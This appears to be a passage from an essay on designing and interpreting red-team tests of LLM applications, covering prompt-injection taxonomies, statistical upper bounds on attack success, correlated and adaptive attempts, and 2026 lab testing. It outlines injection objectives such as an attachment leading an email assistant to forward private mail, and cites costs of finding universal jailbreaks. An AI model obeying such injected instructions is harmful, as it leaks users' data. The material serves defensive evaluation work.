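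OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, mixes several kinds of entry in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 list starts with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. The other seven are supplier risks, poisoned data or models, excessive use of computation, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical indexes used to look up documents, and careless handling of the model's output. Prompt injection is a way of taking control, disclosure is a result, and excessive agency means a system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. An email that makes an assistant forward private mail involves all three. A team that spent a tenth of its effort on each entry would test some objectives several times and might never test whether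 an attacker can plant a false summary.

The OWASP list is more useful for judging exposure. OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Some incidents may also be recorded under their result, such as a data leak. A low count is therefore weak evidence of low exposure. Misinformation ranks among the top risks by incident count, but many of those incidents involve a model's own mistakes and no attacker.

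OWASP also advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model and to limit what the model can do. For example, if the mail software blocks messages to new addresses until the employee approves them, a red team can spend less time on the many ways of persuading the model to send such a message and more on attacking the approval step.

PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text, not by the attacker's objective. Its six classes cover manipulating the instruction, faking its source, disguising the text, giving a social reason to comply, inventing a scenario, and forcing the form of the reply. A red team can use these classes to check how varied its attacks are for each objective. In InjecAgent, one of the agent benchmarks used to test Meta-SecAlign and LocalAlign, only two of the six classes each appear in at least 5% of the templates. In AgentDojo,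 four do. Disguised text appeared in only 5% of the benchmark templates, but in 69% of a sample of attacks from a contest against a simulated assistant.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Does it separate objectives from methods? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (2025) | Four objectives, and what the attacker controls | Yes, apart from the supply-chain heading |
| Wang and colleagues | Four objectives, then the component attacked and the technique | Yes |
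| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Risks of several kinds | No |
| PIAtlas (2026) | How the injected text is built | Yes, by leaving objectives out |

None of the four supplies a whole test plan, so a team could take broad objectives from NIST, divide them by the deployment's assets and permissions, and use PIAtlas to vary the attacks for each resulting objective.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the team makes 300 independent attempts to get private mail forwarded, and all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

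$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, the team would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. The bound applies only to forwarding private mail, and only to attacks like those the team tried. The success rate for fraudulent messages or false summaries could still be anything up to 100%.

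If the team splits the 300 attempts evenly over eight objectives, each gets about 37. If none of those 37 succeeds, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 7.8%. Testing with so few attempts would miss many real weaknesses. *SoK* reports that about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded in two public contests, one of them against a simulated email assistant. At that rate, a team making 37 independent attempts would see no successes 47% of the time.

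Each bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all eight at once, the team can allow each a 0.625% chance of being wrong (5% divided by 8), which raises each bound from 7.8% to 12.8%.

The team can instead choose a bound for each objective and work out how many attempts it needs. Under the same assumptions, 299 clean attempts bring the bound below 1%, 59 bring it below 5%, and 29 bring it below 10%. Aiming for 1% on the two objectives with priority 9, 5% on the two with priority 6 and 10% on the other four would take

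$$2(299)+2(59)+4(29)=832$$

attempts, compared with 2,392 to reach 1% on all eight. Each bound covers the mixture of channels the team used. If half of the 299 attempts arrived by email and half in attachments, the bound for attachments alone would be about 2%.

Most teams can't run enough attempts to rule out much rarer failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes almost 30,000. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has only 520. A model that fails on average once in a thousand attempts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

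Graders that miss successful attacks weaken the result further. In tests by Timm and colleagues, the automated grader missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people had identified. If a grader misses that share of successes, the upper bound on the true success rate after 300 attempts graded as failures rises from 0.99% to about 1.3% (0.99%/0.764).

### When 300 attempts are fewer than they seem

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Teams often break this assumption by writing a few templates and filling them with different names or requests. If the assistant detects a template, its variants will probably all fail, so the later ones add little information.

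With $m$ attempts per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes from the same template, a standard approximation for the effective number of attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the team's 300 attempts come from 12 templates with 25 variants each. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective number to 88, which raises the bound from 1% to 3.3%. If a template's variants always succeed or fail together, the effective number is 12 and the bound is 22%. Kaur recommends statistical models that include the correlation directly, because putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the earlier formula gives only a rough answer.

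When an attacker changes each message after seeing the previous reply, Kaur argues that the whole campaign should count as one attempt, and that another campaign is independent only if it starts again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. If the 300 attempts were three independent campaigns of 100 messages each and none succeeded, the test would have recorded only three failed attacks. The 95% upper bound on a similar campaign's chance of success would then be 63%.

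This does not make adaptive attacks less useful than fixed prompts. A failed campaign can be strong evidence if it would usually have broken a vulnerable model. Suppose a type of campaign breaks 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of adequately protected ones, and the team initially considers both possibilities equally likely. After a failure, the odds that the model is vulnerable are

$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1}=\frac{1}{9},$$

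or a probability of 10%. If the campaign also broke 85% of adequately protected models, the odds after a failure would be 0.10 to 0.15, a probability of 40%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a high success rate against weak models is not enough. The team also needs to know how often the same attack beats a model whose protection it considers acceptable.

Kaur recommends testing an attack on a reference model with a known weakness. For a newly trained defence, the undefended control could be the reference model. If an attack also fails on the control, its failure on the defended model is weak evidence that the defence works.

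Teams can also record how long each campaign lasted. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats red teaming as a time-to-first-success problem, with a fixed number of strategies and messages per strategy. This distinguishes a campaign that succeeds on its third message from one that succeeds on its 80th, and a campaign that reaches the limit without success counts as lasting at least that long. The measure can still show a difference between defences when nearly every campaign eventually succeeds.

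### When results can be pooled

If a team splits 300 attempts over eight objectives and none succeeds, the combined results put an upper bound of 1% on the average success rate across the eight, but not on the rate for each objective. If seven of the objectives had a success rate of zero, the eighth could still have a rate of about 8%.

Kaur argues that finding no failures on one distribution of tests doesn't limit how often a model could fail on another, unless some assumption links the two. Measured transfer can provide evidence for such a link. Suppose the team has tested several versions of one model with adaptive attacks, and the success rates for leaks and for fraudulent messages have stayed within one or two percentage points of each other every time the defence changed. The team could then reasonably pool those two objectives when testing the next version, with a small separate test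 of each in case the pattern has changed.

Positive transfer alone does not justify adding the counts. If training against leaks lowers both rates but leaves one at 2% and the other at 30%, a pooled figure describes neither. The team can still use the transfer value $T$ to forecast a success rate and plan its test around that forecast. If fraudulent messages succeeded 50% of the time on the control and $T$ was 0.4 on a recent version, the forecast is 30%.

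The measurements have to come from the same model family, preferably a recent member. For example, the personality training by Le and colleagues carried over far better on Llama 3 than on Llama 2. Even topics within one objective may need separate results. Timm and colleagues kept their five domains of harmful requests separate, so a jailbreak's success in one domain could not mask its failure in another.

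### Finding failures and covering objectives

Many automated red-teaming tools send more attempts wherever attacks are already succeeding. This finds more failures, but it can leave other objectives almost untested.

*RedTWIZ* (2025) compared ways of dividing conversations among categories of malicious request, such as worms and ransomware. Dividing them evenly gave the lowest attack success rate. The highest, 87.5%, came from a rule that mostly selected the most successful category so far and occasionally tried another. Worms received 24.2% of the conversations under this rule. Because the rule favored categories where attacks succeeded, the 87.5% overstates how often attacks would succeed if every category received the same number of conversations.

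*CART* (2026) describes a run of 99 probes over 12 risk categories. After 12 reconnaissance probes, the tool sent 58 of the remaining 87 to the two weakest categories. The other ten shared 29 probes, or about three each. If reconnaissance gave each category one probe, each of these ten received about four in total. Even if four independent probes all failed, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 53%. The run was a good search for the model's worst weaknesses, but it provides very little evidence about most of the categories.

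A team can avoid this by keeping two budgets. It first makes the planned number of attempts for every objective and calculates the bounds from those alone. It then lets people or an automated tool pursue the weaknesses they find, and reports those successes separately. Past results can guide the second stage, but they go out of date. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that earlier success rates were a strong starting point for choosing attacks, but that feedback during the test was needed to correct the ranking of attacks when the model or defence changed.

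### Leaving one objective out

A list of objectives may still omit the one that a real attacker chooses. Developers can estimate how well their training would protect against an omitted objective by leaving out each objective in turn. With eight objectives, they would train eight versions of the model, each without a different objective, and attack each version with the objective left out of its training. They would also need a version trained on all eight and a matched control.

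The figures below are invented attack success rates for three of the email assistant's objectives.

| Objective left out | Control | Trained on the other seven | Trained on all eight | Transfer from the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | 40% | 10% | 4% | 0.75 |
| Leaked mail | 50% | 30% | 5% | 0.40 |
| False summaries | 40% | 42% | 15% | −0.05 |

This developer could expect some protection against a new kind of unauthorized action, but not against a new way of distorting information. The version trained directly on leaks has a leak rate of 5%, compared with 30% for the other trained version, so examples of leaks should stay in the training data.

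The developer has to sort the examples by their success test, because a collection of harmful requests may include some that ask for private data. The developer should run adaptive attacks on every version with the same budget and check each one for over-refusal. Eight full training runs would be expensive, but repeating only the safety stage costs less, and the developer could rotate through the objectives by leaving out one or two at each release. The result is only a forecast, since a truly new objective may be further from the training data than any of the eight.

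Red teams currently do little of this. Kaur applies a similar idea to kinds of attack, proposing a reporting template with an entry for attack success on held-out attack families. Wallace and colleagues set an early precedent by withholding several kinds of attack from their instruction-hierarchy training. Routine tests of this kind would show whether transfer improves or worsens as models and training methods change.

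Red teams should also retest every objective after each defence update, including those the update did not target, because defences can affect those too. Replaying old attacks is an easy first step, but the team also needs new adaptive attacks.

Small retests reliably detect only large changes. If an update raised an objective's attack success rate from nearly zero to 10%, 59 independent attempts would produce at least one success 99.8% of the time. If the rate rose only to 1%, they would produce one 45% of the time. Comparing two versions takes far more attempts. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts for each version.

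### What laboratories and institutes tested in 2026

One of Anthropic's system cards covers tests of harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations, child safety, self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and election integrity. For agents, Anthropic tested malicious coding, malicious computer use and influence campaigns. It also tested prompt injection with external red teams, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for successful attacks.

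Testing for catastrophic misuse was more specialized. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used expert red teaming in biology and ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task. For the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports internal and external red teaming of the safeguards against cyber misuse. Its later card for the 5.1 models adds external testing by the evaluator METR and an assessment of alignment risk, meaning harm a model might cause through its own behaviour without an attacker.

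OpenAI's published summaries for GPT-6 Astra concentrate on jailbreaks. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest internal attackers. *Path to Astra*, also from OpenAI, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it did not refuse therefore fell by 79%, from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement on one attack objective, but it does not limit how often attacks with other objectives could cause leaks or false answers.

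Prominent government work on cyber risk includes the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations, cited by Timm and colleagues, of the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Capability evaluations help set the harm score by showing how much damage a misused model could do, but they do not measure how easily an attacker could bypass its safeguards or redirect it to another goal.

Outsiders have difficulty turning published results into bounds. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one measurement that gave exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Even a document that covers many objectives may therefore leave readers unable to tell how thoroughly the developer tested each one.

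### Concentrating on catastrophe or testing broadly

The first reason to concentrate on catastrophic misuse is its severity. A company can apologize for a false summary and restore a deleted email, but nobody can undo a biological attack. Models are also becoming more capable of assisting such misuse. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Some safeguards are cheap to defeat. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their tools would spend an average of about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

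Higher stakes also justify requiring stronger evidence. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, this regulator needs 915 attempts without a failure before approving a release. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the number rises to about 92,000.

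But by the same calculation, even 100,000 prompts without a failure hardly change the odds if failures are rare enough, so moving the whole budget to one catastrophic objective would not settle the question. The money would be better spent on campaigns that reliably distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones, on uplift trials, and on limits to what the system can do.

Timm and colleagues give another reason to focus on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers have put most of their safeguard effort into these domains, so a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere too. It is much less safe to infer that a model that is strong there is strong elsewhere, because its strength may come from training and filtering aimed at those domains. Timm and colleagues also used only direct chat requests and static attacks, so even a perfect result on their tests would not show that an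 email assistant ignores instructions in an attachment.

One reason to test many objectives is that other harms are common. In OWASP's ranking, excessive agency rose from sixth to third in 2026 and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that experts' concern about information disclosure closely matches the record of incidents. Another reason is that the first attempts on an objective are the most informative. If every attempt fails, the first 29 independent attempts lower the upper bound on the success rate from 100% to about 10%, while adding 29 to an existing 300 lowers it only from 1.0% to 0.9%.

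The best division depends on who is testing. A laboratory that releases a general model should devote much of its effort to catastrophic misuse, because it is in the best position to prevent it and few organizations have the experts and access to test for it. The laboratory should still keep a minimum number of attempts for every other objective. The company with the email assistant can do little about biological weapons, but nobody else will test whether a stranger's attachment can make its assistant forward private mail. A minimum of 29 attempts for each of its eight objectives would take 232 attempts, fewer than the 299 needed to bring the upper bound on the attack success rate for just one objective below 1%.
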